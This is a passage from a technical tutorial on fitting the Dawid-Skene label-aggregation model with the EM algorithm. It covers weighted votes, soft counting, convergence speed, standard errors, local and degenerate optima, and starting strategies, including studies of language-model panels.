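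Four hundred labels are few for this purpose because most belong to one class. Each of the four rarest tasks has between 13 and 21 labelled examples for estimating a row with six free entries in each model's confusion matrix. The false-positive class seems to have none because the annotators removed such comments from their sample, yet 7,697 comments fall in it under the combined labels. That total is at least plausible, since the annotators discarded 173 comments while collecting their 500.

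On 100 held-out comments, the combined labels agreed with the human labels at 0.70 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Judging whether the Dawid-Skene step helped would require the same score for each model alone. The 100 comments also include only a few from each rare class, where the combined labels look doubtful. Under the combined labels, bug fixing accounts for 1.5% of comments with an identifiable task. That would be about 6 of the 403 such comments in the hand-labelled sample, but the annotators found 26. Code enhancement accounts for 16%, or about 65 comments, but the annotators found 20. The hand-labelled sample was drawn at random from the same collection, stratified by programming language, so differences this large probably reflect labelling errors. The researchers instead interpreted the low figure for bug fixing as a sign that programmers seldom ask AI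 for that kind of help.

A third language model would have cost little and changed the arithmetic. With seven classes, three classifiers have 132 unknowns and 342 free numbers.

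## Fitting the model with EM

The formulas from the three-classifier example fail on most real data. With a fourth classifier there are more equations than unknowns, and in a finite sample no parameter values satisfy them all. Crowd workers skip most items, and many tasks have more than two classes. In these cases, analysts look for the parameter values that maximize the likelihood, usually with the EM algorithm.

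### Why the maximum has no formula

For item i, let a_i be the probability of its answers if the true label is positive and b_i their probability if it is negative. These are the two products in the formula for P(x). Let z_i be 1 if the true label is positive and 0 if it is negative. If we knew the true labels, the logarithm of the likelihood would be

$$\sum_{i}\Big[z_i\ln(p\,a_i) + (1-z_i)\ln\big((1-p)\,b_i\big)\Big]$$

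The logarithm turns the products inside a_i and b_i into sums, so each parameter has its own terms. Only A's answers on truly positive items affect the best value of s_A, which is the share of those items that A labelled positive.

Without the true labels, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln L = \sum_i \ln\big(p\,a_i + (1-p)\,b_i\big)$$

The logarithm of a sum doesn't split, so the parameters stay entangled. Setting the derivative with respect to s_j to zero gives

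$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,x_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i}$$

where x_ij is classifier j's answer on item i and q_i is the item's posterior. This looks like a solution, but q_i depends on every parameter, including s_j itself. The EM algorithm turns the equation into an updating rule. It starts from some parameter values, computes the posteriors (the E-step), puts them into the right-hand side to get new parameter values (the M-step), and repeats. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave the procedure its name and a general theory. They noted that statisticians had already proposed it many times for particular problems.

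### The E-step: a weighted vote

The E-step is Bayes' rule, q_i = p a_i / (p a_i + (1 − p) b_i). It is easier to interpret after we take the logarithm of the odds, as Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, do:

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_j \ln\frac{1-s_j}{t_j} + \sum_j x_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad w_j = \ln\frac{s_j}{1-s_j} + \ln\frac{t_j}{1-t_j}$$

The first two terms are the same for every item. The third is a weighted vote, in which a "positive" from classifier j adds w_j. A guesser has a weight of 0, and a classifier with a negative Youden index has a negative weight, so its "positive" is evidence for "negative".

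The weight is the distance between what a "positive" adds to the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − t)), and what a "negative" adds, ln((1 − s)/t). At the true parameters of the example these are:

| Classifier | Added by "positive" | Added by "negative" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.50 | −2.08 | 3.58 |
| B | +2.08 | −1.50 | 3.58 |
| C | +0.85 | −0.85 | 1.69 |

The prevalence of 0.4 contributes another −0.41. A and B have equal weights, but A's "negative" is stronger evidence than its "positive", because A rarely misses a positive item and often labels negative items positive. For pattern 101, A's +1.50 and B's −1.50 cancel, and C's vote brings the total to 0.44, which is a posterior of 0.61. If fewer than 30% of the items were positive, the item would be classified as negative despite its two "positive" answers.

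The weighted vote differs from the majority vote more often when the panel is larger and its members differ more in accuracy. Raykar and colleagues simulated five radiologists judging 2,115 regions in mammograms, 497 of them cancerous. Two were experts, with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, specificities of 0.95 and 0.85, and weights of 5.14 and 3.12. The other three were novices who did barely better than chance, and their weights are 0.77, 1.02 and 0.52. If all three novices say "cancer" and both experts say "benign", the majority vote is "cancer", but the posterior probability of cancer is about 2.5%.

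With more than two classes, the posterior probability of class k is proportional to p_k times the product of the entries θ_jkl for the labels l the item received. Each classifier's vote then has a separate weight for each combination of class and label.

### The M-step: soft counting

The M-step re-estimates the parameters by counting, as we would if we knew the true labels, except that each item counts partly as positive and partly as negative:

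$$p = \frac1n\sum_i q_i, \qquad s_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,x_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad t_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)(1-x_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}$$

An item with a posterior of 0.736 adds 0.736 to the soft count of positive items and 0.264 to the soft count of negative ones. Each classifier's sums include only the items it labelled. With more than two classes, θ_jkl is the soft count of class-k items that classifier j labelled l, divided by the soft count of all class-k items it labelled.

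### One pass on the example

We start from the estimates that came from grading A, B and C against the majority vote. The E-step gives these posteriors:

| Pattern (A, B, C) | Items | Posterior | Soft count of positives | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1,026 | 0.993 | 1,019 | 1,008 |
| 110 | 474 | 0.926 | 439 | 432 |
| 101 | 414 | 0.736 | 305 | 252 |
| 100 | 486 | 0.198 | 96 | 108 |
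| 011 | 184 | 0.732 | 135 | 112 |
| 010 | 216 | 0.195 | 42 | 48 |
| 001 | 676 | 0.051 | 35 | 28 |
| 000 | 1,524 | 0.005 | 7 | 12 |

The soft counts sum to about 2,077, so the new prevalence is 2,077/5,000 = 0.4155. A answered "positive" in the first four rows, which hold 1,859 of the soft positives, so its new sensitivity is 1,859/2,077 = 0.895. The other parameters follow in the same way:

| Parameter | Graded against the majority | After one pass | Truth |
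|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.420 | 0.4155 | 0.400 |
| A: sensitivity / specificity | 0.912 / 0.833 | 0.895 / 0.815 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| B: sensitivity / specificity | 0.803 / 0.926 | 0.787 / 0.909 | 0.8 / 0.9 |
| C: sensitivity / specificity | 0.774 / 0.767 | 0.719 / 0.724 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

C's estimates change the most. C is correct on 910 of the 1,300 items where A and B disagree. Majority voting counted it as correct on all 1,300, and soft counting reduces that to about 1,003. C's Youden index falls from 0.541 to 0.442, most of the way to the true value of 0.4. B's sensitivity moves slightly away from the true value, from 0.803 to 0.787, because an EM pass improves the overall fit but can make individual estimates less accurate.

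On this data, EM gives the same labels as the majority vote. Both in this pass and at the true parameters, the posterior probability of being positive is above one half for every pattern with two or three "positive" answers and below one half for every other pattern. EM does change the estimated accuracy of the classifiers and the confidence attached to each label. For example, the majority vote labels patterns 110 and 101 both positive, but at the true parameters 91% of the items with pattern 110 are positive and only 61% of those with pattern 101.

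### Why no pass lowers the likelihood

The proof uses one objective that depends on both the labels and the parameters. Let q be any list of soft labels, whether or not they are the correct posteriors, and write θ for the parameters p, s and t together. Define

$$F(q,\theta) = \sum_i\left[q_i\ln\frac{p\,a_i}{q_i} + (1-q_i)\ln\frac{(1-p)\,b_i}{1-q_i}\right]$$

Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, use this objective for the one-coin model. By Bayes' rule, p a_i is the probability of the item's answers, P_i, times the correct posterior, which we can call q_i*. Substituting that, and the matching expression for (1 − p) b_i, gives

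$$F(q,\theta) = \ln L(\theta) - \sum_i\left[q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{q_i^*} + (1-q_i)\ln\frac{1-q_i}{1-q_i^*}\right]$$

The bracketed term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the soft label and the correct posterior, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two are equal. So F never exceeds the log-likelihood, and equals it when the soft labels are the correct posteriors.

The E-step holds θ fixed and sets q to the posteriors, which maximizes F over q and raises it to ln L(θ). The M-step holds q fixed and uses the soft-counting formulas to find the θ that maximizes F. The log-likelihood at the new θ is at least the new F, which is at least the old log-likelihood, so the likelihood cannot fall.

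In the example, F is 62.3 below the maximum log-likelihood after the first E-step. The M-step raises it to 16.0 below the maximum, and the next E-step raises it to 4.7 below, where it equals the log-likelihood at the current parameters. After a second full pass, the log-likelihood is 0.8 below the maximum.

Dempster and colleagues proved the same result for hidden-data problems in general. In their version, the M-step only has to improve on the current parameters, not find the best ones.

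### Slow but sure

The argument above explains the "sure" in Dawid and Skene's phrase "slow but sure". Each pass raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and the estimates stay between 0 and 1 because they are always proportions. EM also has no step size to tune. A general-purpose method such as Newton's can overshoot and end up with a lower likelihood or a negative probability. However, EM is guaranteed only to never lower the likelihood, and it may still stop at a wrong solution.

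The example also shows how slowly EM can converge. C's Youden index falls to a nearly exact 0.404 after three passes, but the prevalence is still about 0.408 after ten passes and 0.404 after twenty, and it takes about forty to reach 0.401. Near the solution, each pass removes only about 7% of the remaining error.

Dempster and colleagues show that, close to the solution, the fraction of the error that remains after each pass equals the fraction of the information about the parameters that is lost because the labels are hidden. In their genetics example with 197 animals, about 13% of the error remains after each pass, so a few passes are enough. In our example, 93% remains in the slowest direction, in which the prevalence changes while the sensitivities and specificities adjust to keep the positive rates and covariances the same. Only the third moment distinguishes these solutions, and only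 weakly. Different parameters can therefore converge at very different speeds in the same run.

When EM converges at a steady rate, an analyst can also estimate that rate from the last few passes and use it to jump toward the solution. For example, if 93% of the error remains after each pass, the remaining distance is about 13 times the latest change. Dempster and colleagues suggest this method, and also suggest using second derivatives, which requires more storage. Unlike an ordinary EM pass, a jump can lower the likelihood, so the analyst should check that it has gone up.

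### What the user has to decide

EM can start from labels or from parameters. Raykar and colleagues use the share of "positive" votes on each item as its first soft label, so pattern 110 starts at 0.67. Others start from the majority vote, breaking ties at random, or from accuracies measured elsewhere. Starting with every classifier as a guesser fails, because all the posteriors then equal the prevalence, the M-step returns guessers again, and the posteriors never change. Other starts can lead to different solutions, so people usually run EM several times from different starts.

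EM also needs a rule for when to stop. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, stop when the class shares change by less than 0.0001 in a pass. They had first wanted to wait until the labels stopped changing, but on one data set of 4,628 items the labels were still changing after 100 passes. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*, a Python routine for fitting the model, runs at most 100 passes by default and stops earlier if its objective changes by less than 0.00001.

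The estimates can change little in a pass and still be far from their final values. In the example, the rule on class shares would leave the prevalence within about 0.001 of its final value, which is fine. But if each pass removed only 1% of the error, the remaining error would be about 100 times the latest change, and more than a third of the initial error would be left after 100 passes. Stopping once the verdicts settle is even worse. In the example they never change, so this rule would end the run after one pass, with C's Youden index still at 0.442.

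With large panels, multiplying the probabilities directly can fail. The product of 1,100 probabilities near one half is smaller than any positive number that standard computer arithmetic can represent, so it rounds to zero. If both products round to zero, the posterior becomes 0/0. Adding logarithms instead, as the weighted vote does, avoids this. With many classes, the program should also subtract the largest logarithm from all of them before converting back to probabilities.

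If a crowd worker makes no errors on five truly positive items, the zero error count gives an estimated sensitivity s of 1. The logarithm of 1 − s is then minus infinity, so a single "negative" from this worker rules out a positive label, whatever the other workers answer. Gao and Zhou point out that an estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there, so they keep each estimate between a small number λ and 1 − λ. The alternative is to add a few imaginary answers to every count, which is equivalent to using a prior.

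Each pass takes little computation. The E-step needs about one operation per class for each label, or 30,000 for the 15,000 labels in the example. Grouping items that have the same pattern of labels cuts that to 48. Grouping saves much less when classifiers skip items, because few items then share a pattern.

### Standard errors

EM produces estimates without any measure of their precision. The standard way to get approximate variances is to invert the information matrix, which is the negative of the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the maximum. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.016 for the prevalence, compared with 0.007 if the true labels of all 5,000 items were known. The three classifiers' answers on 5,000 items therefore determine the prevalence about as precisely as 930 items with known true labels would.

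A stopping error of 0.001 hardly matters when the standard error is 0.016. Even after a single pass, the prevalence estimate of 0.4155 is only about one standard error from the truth. Slow convergence and large standard errors both result from the information lost with the missing labels, so when EM converges slowly, wide confidence intervals are to be expected.

Raykar and colleagues suggest what they call a crude approximation, which treats the soft counts as observed counts. The standard error of A's sensitivity is then that of a proportion measured on about 2,000 positive items, or 0.0067. The information matrix gives a larger standard error, 0.016, because it accounts for the uncertainty about which items are positive, which the approximation ignores.

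The bootstrap requires no calculus. The analyst draws 5,000 items at random from the data with replacement, runs EM on them, repeats this a few hundred times, and measures how much the estimates vary. Each run should start from the original solution, because a run that converges to the mirror solution would greatly inflate the measured spread.

A Bayesian analysis gives a distribution for each parameter instead of a point estimate and a standard error. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020), an earlier version of the paper on the rater package, fits the model by drawing thousands of samples from that distribution. The sampler needs derivatives, which don't exist for the hidden labels because they are discrete, so the package sums the labels out of the likelihood. It then applies Bayes' rule to each sample and averages the results to get each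 item's class probabilities. On Dawid and Skene's 45 patients, the probability that the first anaesthetist correctly recognizes a patient in the healthiest grade has a mean of 0.86 and a 90% interval from 0.79 to 0.93. Most patients' grades are almost certain, but the third patient has a probability of 0.39 of being in grade 1 and 0.61 of being in grade 2.

### Hard labels

In *Fast Dawid-Skene*, Sinha and colleagues change only the E-step, assigning each item entirely to its most probable class, so the M-step counts whole items. The number of possible labellings is finite and the objective never decreases, so the labels must eventually stop changing, and they usually do so quickly. On seven public data sets, this version ran between 2.7 and 7.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. Its final labels were similarly accurate on most of them, but clearly less accurate on an eight-class image data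 set with at most three labels per item. The likelihood was lower on all seven.

Sinha and colleagues scored the labels but did not check the estimated error rates, which hard assignment distorts. In the running example, the first E-step rounds every posterior back to the majority label. The M-step then returns the initial estimates, and the procedure stops with C's Youden index at 0.541. Starting from the true parameters would give the same result, because rounding counts all 414 items with pattern 101 as positive, although 162 of them are negative.

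Their hybrid version runs soft EM until the class shares change by less than 0.005 in a pass, then switches to hard labels. It reached nearly the same likelihood as soft EM on the seven data sets. On the example, it would switch after the second pass and immediately return to the majority's grading. Hard labels are reasonable for someone who needs only the labels and needs them quickly, but soft counts are the better choice for estimating how good the classifiers are.

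### Priors on the error rates

A prior states which error rates are plausible before we see the data. Raykar and colleagues use a beta distribution for each sensitivity and specificity. With parameters α and β, the M-step for the sensitivity becomes

$$s_j = \frac{\alpha - 1 + \sum_i q_i\,x_{ij}}{\alpha + \beta - 2 + \sum_i q_i}$$

which adds α − 1 imaginary correct answers and β − 1 imaginary wrong ones. With α = 5 and β = 2, the worker with five correct answers out of five gets an estimate of 9/10 and no longer has a veto. A classifier with 2,000 positive items barely notices the difference. Dempster and colleagues show that EM still never moves downhill, with the likelihood times the prior now taking the place of the likelihood. They also expect an informative prior to speed up convergence, because it replaces some of the missing information.

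A strong prior causes problems when it is wrong, and the details of even a weak prior can matter. The rater package's default prior is worth about eight imaginary answers per true class, 60% of them correct. With K classes, each kind of error has a parameter of 3.2/(K − 1), which is below 1 when there are five or more classes. A prior with a parameter below 1 is highest at a probability of 0, so it pushes the estimated probabilities of rare errors towards 0. This does little harm when the package samples from the whole distribution, as it does by default. But the package can also search for the single most probable set of parameters, which Pullin and colleagues suggest for very large data sets, especially those with many classes. With five or more classes, the default prior doesn't protect that search against estimates of 0.

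Raykar and colleagues also replace the common prevalence with a separate prediction for each item. A classifier makes these predictions from the items' features, and it is trained during the same EM run. The E-step combines the radiologists' votes with the classifier's prediction for the image, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the soft labels.

### Online updating

Ordinary EM goes through all the stored answers on every pass, which is awkward when items arrive in a stream. Verma, Mohajer and Touri (2025), in *Multi-Agent Fact Checking*, consider agents that label incoming statements true or false. They assume the one-coin model, with half of the statements true. When statement t + 1 arrives, their algorithm performs an E-step on that statement alone and then adjusts each agent's estimated error rate e_j:

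$$e_j \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)\,e_j + \eta_t \times \Pr(\text{agent } j \text{ was wrong on this statement})$$

The probability comes from the weighted vote at the current estimates, and η_t is a step size that shrinks over time, such as 1/(t + 1). With that choice, the estimate is a running average of the agent's soft errors. After each update, the algorithm can discard the statement, so it stores little more than one number per agent. If two agents with estimated error rates of 0 disagree, the vote is undefined, so the algorithm resets its estimates whenever two or more of them come too close to 0 or 1, and it loosens these limits after each reset.

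The algorithm saves memory but loses some accuracy because it never revisits early statements that it processed with poor estimates. With steps of 1/(t + 1), how fast an early error fades depends on the fraction of it that one pass of EM would remove. For three agents with accuracies of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.7, that fraction is about 16% in the slowest direction, so halving the error takes roughly 75 times as many statements. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/t^0.7, also meet the conditions of Verma and colleagues' convergence proof. They correct early errors much sooner but make the later estimates noisier.

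The proof guarantees that the estimates converge, but not necessarily to the true error rates. They can also converge to those rates with the class labels swapped, or to a solution in which the algorithm treats one agent as always correct and measures the others against it.

Sinha and colleagues use a simpler scheme for crowdsourced labels. They fit the model to an initial batch, label each new item by majority vote, update the error rates, relabel that one item and update the rates once more. On a two-class sentiment data set with five labels per item, this reached an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 90.7% for refitting everything. With two labels per item, the accuracies were 83.6% and 85.6%.

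## Local optima, degenerate solutions and starting points

EM never lowers the likelihood from one iteration to the next, but the solution it reaches depends on where it starts. In the invented example, a run that starts from the majority vote reaches the true parameters. Runs from other starting points end at the mirror solution, or stop at points where nearby parameter values have a higher likelihood. Real panels can pose a worse problem, in which a useless solution has a higher likelihood than a useful one.

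### Two peaks and a valley

If a log-likelihood has the shape of a single hill, a procedure that keeps climbing will end up at the top. Mathematicians call such a function concave: its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. The Dawid-Skene log-likelihood is not concave. (Papers usually call the problem "non-convex", because optimization software minimizes the negative of the log-likelihood.)

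Label swapping is enough to prove that the log-likelihood is not concave. In the example, the true parameters and their mirror image have the same log-likelihood. Halfway between them, the prevalence is 0.5 and A has a sensitivity of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 and a specificity of (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, so its Youden index is 0. The Youden indices of B and C are also 0. Three classifiers with these parameters would agree only by chance, so the midpoint fits the counts badly, and its log-likelihood is about 990 lower than at the true parameters or their mirror image.

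Ibrahim and colleagues note that EM guarantees convergence only to a local optimum, a point with nothing better nearby. But according to MIT lecture notes, the 1977 paper by Dempster and colleagues proved that EM never lowers the likelihood, while the conditions it gave for reaching a local maximum were not sufficient. Sinha and colleagues prove convergence to a local maximum for their hard-label version, but only for runs that start close to one.

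### Where EM stops in the example

EM stops wherever a pass returns the parameters it started with. The example has at least these stopping places, and each of the last four has a mirror image too:

| Solution | Prevalence | Log-likelihood below the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The true parameters | 0.40 | 0 |
| The mirror solution | 0.60 | 0 |
| B is always right | 0.38 | 65 |
| A is always right | 0.48 | 76 |
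| C is always right | 0.46 | 497 |
| All three guess | any | 876 |

The last row is the uninformative start, from which EM never moves. It is a saddle, like a mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. A small departure from it is enough to get EM moving. Near the saddle, one pass changes the Youden indices to

$$J_k' = J_k + \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{\mathrm{cov}(j,k)}{r_j(1-r_j)}\,J_j$$

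where r_j is classifier j's positive rate. In the example, this multiplies a small departure by about 1.7 per pass, so Youden indices of 0.001 grow to about 0.2 in ten passes. If the starting indices are −0.001 instead, they grow just as fast towards the mirror solution.

EM cannot leave a solution in which one classifier is always right, and an analyst could easily start from one. Suppose classifier A is a senior doctor, and we use A's answers as the first guess at the true labels. The first M-step gives A a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. In the next E-step, the posterior probability of being positive is exactly 1 for every item A called positive and exactly 0 for every other item, whatever B and C answered. These posteriors match the first guess, so the next M-step gives the same estimates, and they never change.

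This stopping point is not a local maximum. Lowering A's specificity from 1 to 0.99, with everything else fixed, raises the log-likelihood by 2.5. EM can't take that step because each pass multiplies A's current error rate, which is zero, by some factor. Starting near the boundary instead of on it only partly solves the problem. If A's error rates start at 0.001, they grow by about 10% per pass at first, and a rule that stops when the class shares change by less than 0.0001 would end the run immediately.

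With only one label per item, EM stops after one pass from any starting point, because that pass makes the model reproduce the classifier's positive rate exactly. For example, classifier A labels 48% of items positive. If we start at a prevalence of 0.5 with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.75, EM stops at a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.76. If we start both at 0.55 instead, it stops at 0.53 and 0.57. *LADDER* (2026), a study of self-assessment under noisy feedback, includes a Dawid-Skene baseline with one label per item. It starts the baseline from true- and false-positive rates of 0.75 and 0.25 inside a field of expertise and 0.55 and 0.45 outside it, and acknowledges that the baseline's gains depend on the initialization.

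### Projected EM

Gao and Zhou's projected EM keeps every estimated accuracy between λ and 1 − λ so that none can get stuck at 0 or 1. These limits would bias the estimate for a very good classifier, so Gao and Zhou drop them in a final M-step that produces the reported accuracies.

They analyse the one-coin model, with a starting rule of their own. If a classifier has accuracy a on both classes, its positive rate is r = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a), which we can solve for a:

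$$a = \frac{r - (1-p)}{2p-1}$$

For C in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.6)/(−0.2) = 0.7, the correct value. The prevalence is a root of a quadratic equation built from the average answers. The two roots add up to 1 and give the two mirror solutions. Gao and Zhou choose between them by assuming that the average accuracy is above one half.

The rule fails when the classes are balanced, because every one-coin classifier then has a positive rate of 0.5 and the formula becomes 0/0. Near balance it magnifies sampling error in r, by a factor of five at a prevalence of 0.4. The rule also relies heavily on the one-coin assumption, so it would give A and B, which err more on one class than the other, accuracies of 0.6 and 1.1.

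Gao and Zhou prove that, from this start, the share of wrong labels falls exponentially as the number of classifiers grows, and that the bound already holds after the first pass. They also prove that, with high probability, ordinary EM produces the same sequence of labels as projected EM if every classifier's accuracy is farther from 0 and 1 than λ plus a margin. The margin shrinks as the number of items grows and is about 0.08 for 5,000 items. They suggest this is why ordinary EM behaves well in practice, since the accuracies of real workers are usually closer to one half.

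The explanation is plausible, but the theorem applies only to very large data sets. Its conditions on λ cannot all be met unless there are more than 200,000 items, even if almost every worker is perfect. The cap also only keeps estimates from reaching values that EM can no longer change, and does not stop a run from converging to the wrong local optimum.

### When the wrong peak is higher

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested how much the starting point matters for a panel of nine small language models. The models answered 1,560 questions, mostly four-option multiple choice. The researchers fitted a one-coin model, in which a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other answers that the panel gave. They split the questions in half ten different ways, each time fitting the one-coin model to one half without labels and testing it on the other.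 They kept the estimated accuracies between 0.02 and 0.98 in every fit.

For each split, they ran EM from 25 starts. Four gave every model the same accuracy (0.3, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9, with 0.6 as the default), one used each model's rate of agreement with the most common answer, and the other 20 used random accuracies between 0.05 and 0.95. They did this in two settings, with either eight sampled answers or one per model and question.

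| Setting | Runs that reached the default run's solution | Log-likelihood of the other runs, compared with the default | Test accuracy of the default solution | Test accuracy of the other solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answers | 247 of 250 | 9,568 to 9,889 lower | 75.0–79.5% | as low as 8.5% |
| One answer | 184 of 250 | 33 to 114 higher | 71.3–74.5% | about 9% |

With eight answers, the textbook method of running EM from several starting points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood worked. Three random starts reached poor solutions, but their likelihoods were so much lower that they would have been discarded. With one answer, every split had a degenerate solution that fitted the data better than the useful one. The degenerate solution assigned very low accuracies to the strongest models, so their votes counted against the answers they gave. It was right about 9%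 of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

A solution in which every model is always wrong can fit almost as well as the correct one. Suppose three models each answer four-option questions correctly half the time and spread their wrong answers evenly. All three will agree on 14% of the questions, exactly two will agree on 58%, and all three will differ on 28%. If all three models were always wrong, the predicted shares would be 11%, 67% and 22%. This solution is always possible because three answers leave at least one of the four options unchosen, and that option could be the truth. The log-likelihood of the correct parameters is higher by only 0.015 units per question, or about 12 units over 780 questions. If the models chose the same wrong options often enough to move 5% of the questions from "all differ" to "two agree", the always-wrong solution would have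 the higher likelihood.

Rozza and colleagues saw something similar in small panels. They refitted the model on all 84 possible panels of three models, this time using the eight sampled answers but counting them together as one answer's worth of evidence. On 58 of the panels, the fit collapsed to an average estimated accuracy of 15.8%, with every model's vote counting against the answer it gave. The fit reached the same solution when it started from accuracies of 0.6 or 0.9, or from agreement with the most common answer. This solution had a higher likelihood than the accuracies the researchers had measured with the true labels, so a better search for the maximum would not have helped. When the eight answers counted as eight separate pieces of evidence, no panel collapsed from the default start.

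Running EM from many random starts and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood can give a much worse answer than running it once from a sensible start. In the single-answer setting, 56 of the 200 random runs ended in the degenerate solution. At that rate, ten random starts would include at least one such run about 96% of the time, and the highest-likelihood rule would select it.

The rule is sound if the model is correct and the data are plentiful, because the highest peak of the likelihood then lies near the true parameters or their mirror image. It fails when the model is wrong in a way that gives some other solution a higher likelihood. Here the model was wrong in at least two ways. It treats the list of candidate answers as fixed in advance, although the list was made up of the panel's own answers. It also assumes independent errors, but the language models gave the same wrong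 answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Rozza and colleagues also propose a check that requires no labels. On one split, the collapsed three-model fits agreed with the panel's most common answer on 17% of the questions on average, compared with 67% for the other fits. Flagging any fit that agrees less than 40% of the time caught 54 of the 58 collapsed fits and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26. The check assumes that the most common answer is usually right, so it would also flag a correct fit on a panel where guessers outnumber a few experts. Such panels are where the model can improve most on a vote.

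### Choosing where to start

Most implementations start from the majority vote or something close to it. This takes almost no computation and, whenever the vote is right more often than not, starts the run closer to the correct solution than to the one with the labels swapped. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016), which studies a hard-label relative of EM for the Dawid-Skene model, considers a more elaborate start that clusters the items, and recommends the majority vote as an alternative that needs less computation.

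The majority vote is a poor starting point when good classifiers are rare. Gao and Zhou analyze the case in which a few experts are always right and all the other workers guess. The vote succeeds only if the number of experts is large compared with the square root of the number of workers. With 20 experts among 400 workers, it is wrong on about 15% of the items, and with 5 experts, on about 40%.

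Random starts are the other common choice. Latent GOLD, a commercial program for models of this kind, uses ten sets of random starting values by default. *Boundary, identification and local solution issues*, a guide from its developer, Statistical Innovations, recommends multiple starts as the best protection against local solutions. With two classes, unrestricted random starts often lead to the mirror solution. *SkillAggregation* (2024) mostly avoids this in its Dawid-Skene baseline for language-model judges by drawing every starting sensitivity and specificity between 0.5 and 1. This range reflects an assumption that all the judges are better than chance, as does Rozza and colleagues' default of 0.6 for every model.

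Some projects have a few true labels, which can supply starting values. *Unequal Voices* (2025) fits a related mixture model with starting values from expert-labelled items, also runs EM from random starts, and keeps the solution with the highest likelihood. If that solution came from a random start, the procedure discards the information from the experts' labels. Comparing each solution with the labelled items before choosing would be safer.

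A prior can also break the tie between mirror solutions. The user's guide for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, suggests one. With two classes, it is equivalent to adding four imaginary correct answers per class for each classifier. In the example, this puts the mirror solution about 35 log units below the true one. This gap comes entirely from the prior, so it is the same for 50 items as for 5,000. A run that starts on the mirror side still ends there, but an analyst who compares the two solutions will now choose the right one. The prior adds no imaginary wrong answers, so an EM run with it can still freeze at an estimate of 1.

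If several runs of EM end with nearly the same likelihood but quite different parameters, the data usually contain too little information to determine the parameters, and better starting points cannot fix that. *Weak Identifiability in Latent Class Analysis*, by Berzofsky and Biemer, describes likelihoods with flat regions that contain many local maxima of almost equal height.

### The spectral meta-learner

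The covariances between classifiers provide a better first guess than the majority vote when the classifiers differ a lot in quality. Parisi and colleagues use them to approximate the weighted vote of the E-step. When a classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both near one half, its weight w_j is close to four times its Youden index J_j. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix is proportional to the Youden indices, so its entries can serve as the weights. The resulting vote, which Parisi and colleagues call the spectral meta-learner, codes the answers as +1 and −1 and takes the sign of the weighted total as the label. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they choose it by assuming that most classifiers are better than random.

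The spectral vote gives the same result as a simple majority in the running example, because with weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 any two classifiers outvote the third. It needs a larger panel to be useful. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers labelling 600 items, with Youden indices spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.6, so many were worse than guessing. The spectral vote was clearly more accurate than the majority vote, and running EM from it improved accuracy only slightly more.

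They then made 33 of the 100 classifiers a cartel that followed a target unrelated to the truth. With this cartel, EM started from the majority vote sometimes ended in a local maximum with low accuracy. The eigenvector is much less sensitive to such a cartel. With very many items, the cartel has no effect on it, provided that the honest classifiers have a larger sum of squared Youden indices than the cartel, whose indices are measured against its own target. With a cartel of 20%, the spectral vote was still nearly perfect, while the majority vote and EM started from that vote were far from perfect. All the methods failed when the cartel was large enough.

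The same paper has results for 17 real data sets, each labelled by 33 machine-learning programs. Where the programs' errors were roughly independent, EM gave similar results from the majority vote and the spectral vote. On data sets where the typical program was barely better than chance, EM from the majority vote sometimes did badly, including on two sets of stock-market data. EM from the spectral vote avoided those failures and had an equal or higher median accuracy on every data set. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that a vote with approximate weights can be far from the best possible when one classifier is much better than all the others.

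### Two stages with a guarantee

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, start EM with a method that works for any number of classes and comes with a proof. They combine a large, sparse crowd into three classifiers, then solve for them with the moment equations.

One way to find a starting point for EM begins by dividing the workers at random into three groups and averaging the labels within each group for every item. Three individual workers may have no items in common, but three groups usually do. Workers in different groups err independently given the true label, so each group's average behaves like the output of one classifier with its own confusion matrix. The second moments measure how often two groups give each pair of labels, and the third moments measure how often all three groups give each combination of three labels.

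With K classes, linear algebra recovers the three matrices from these moments. A change of coordinates turns the second-moment matrix into the identity. In the new coordinates, the third moments form a three-dimensional array with one component per class. The components are at right angles to one another, and repeated multiplication finds them one at a time. Each component gives a class share and that class's label probabilities for one group. The algebra doesn't determine which component belongs to which class, so the procedure assigns each one to the class whose label has the highest probability in it.

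Once the group matrices are known, each worker's confusion matrix can be computed from how often the worker's labels coincide with those of another group. Ordinary EM then starts from these estimates. In the running example, each group would be a single classifier, and the moments would give the true parameters directly.

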